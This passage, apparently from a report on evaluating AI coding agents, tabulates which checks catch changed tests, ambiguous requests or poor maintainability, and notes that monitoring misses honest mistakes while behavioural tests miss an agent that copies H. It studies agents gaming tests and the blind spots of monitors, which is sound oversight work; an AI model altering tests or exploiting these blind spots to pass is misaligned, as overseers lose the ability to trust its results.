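| Changed tests or settings | Only if the program is also wrong | Good if the change is visible | Good |
| A request with several meanings | None | Can flag the problem | None |
| Poor maintainability or appearance | Limited | Partial | None |

Monitoring and behavioural tests have almost opposite weaknesses. Monitoring cannot catch an agent that writes program S by honest mistake, because its record shows no sign of cheating, and behavioural tests cannot catch one that copies H, because it passes them all.
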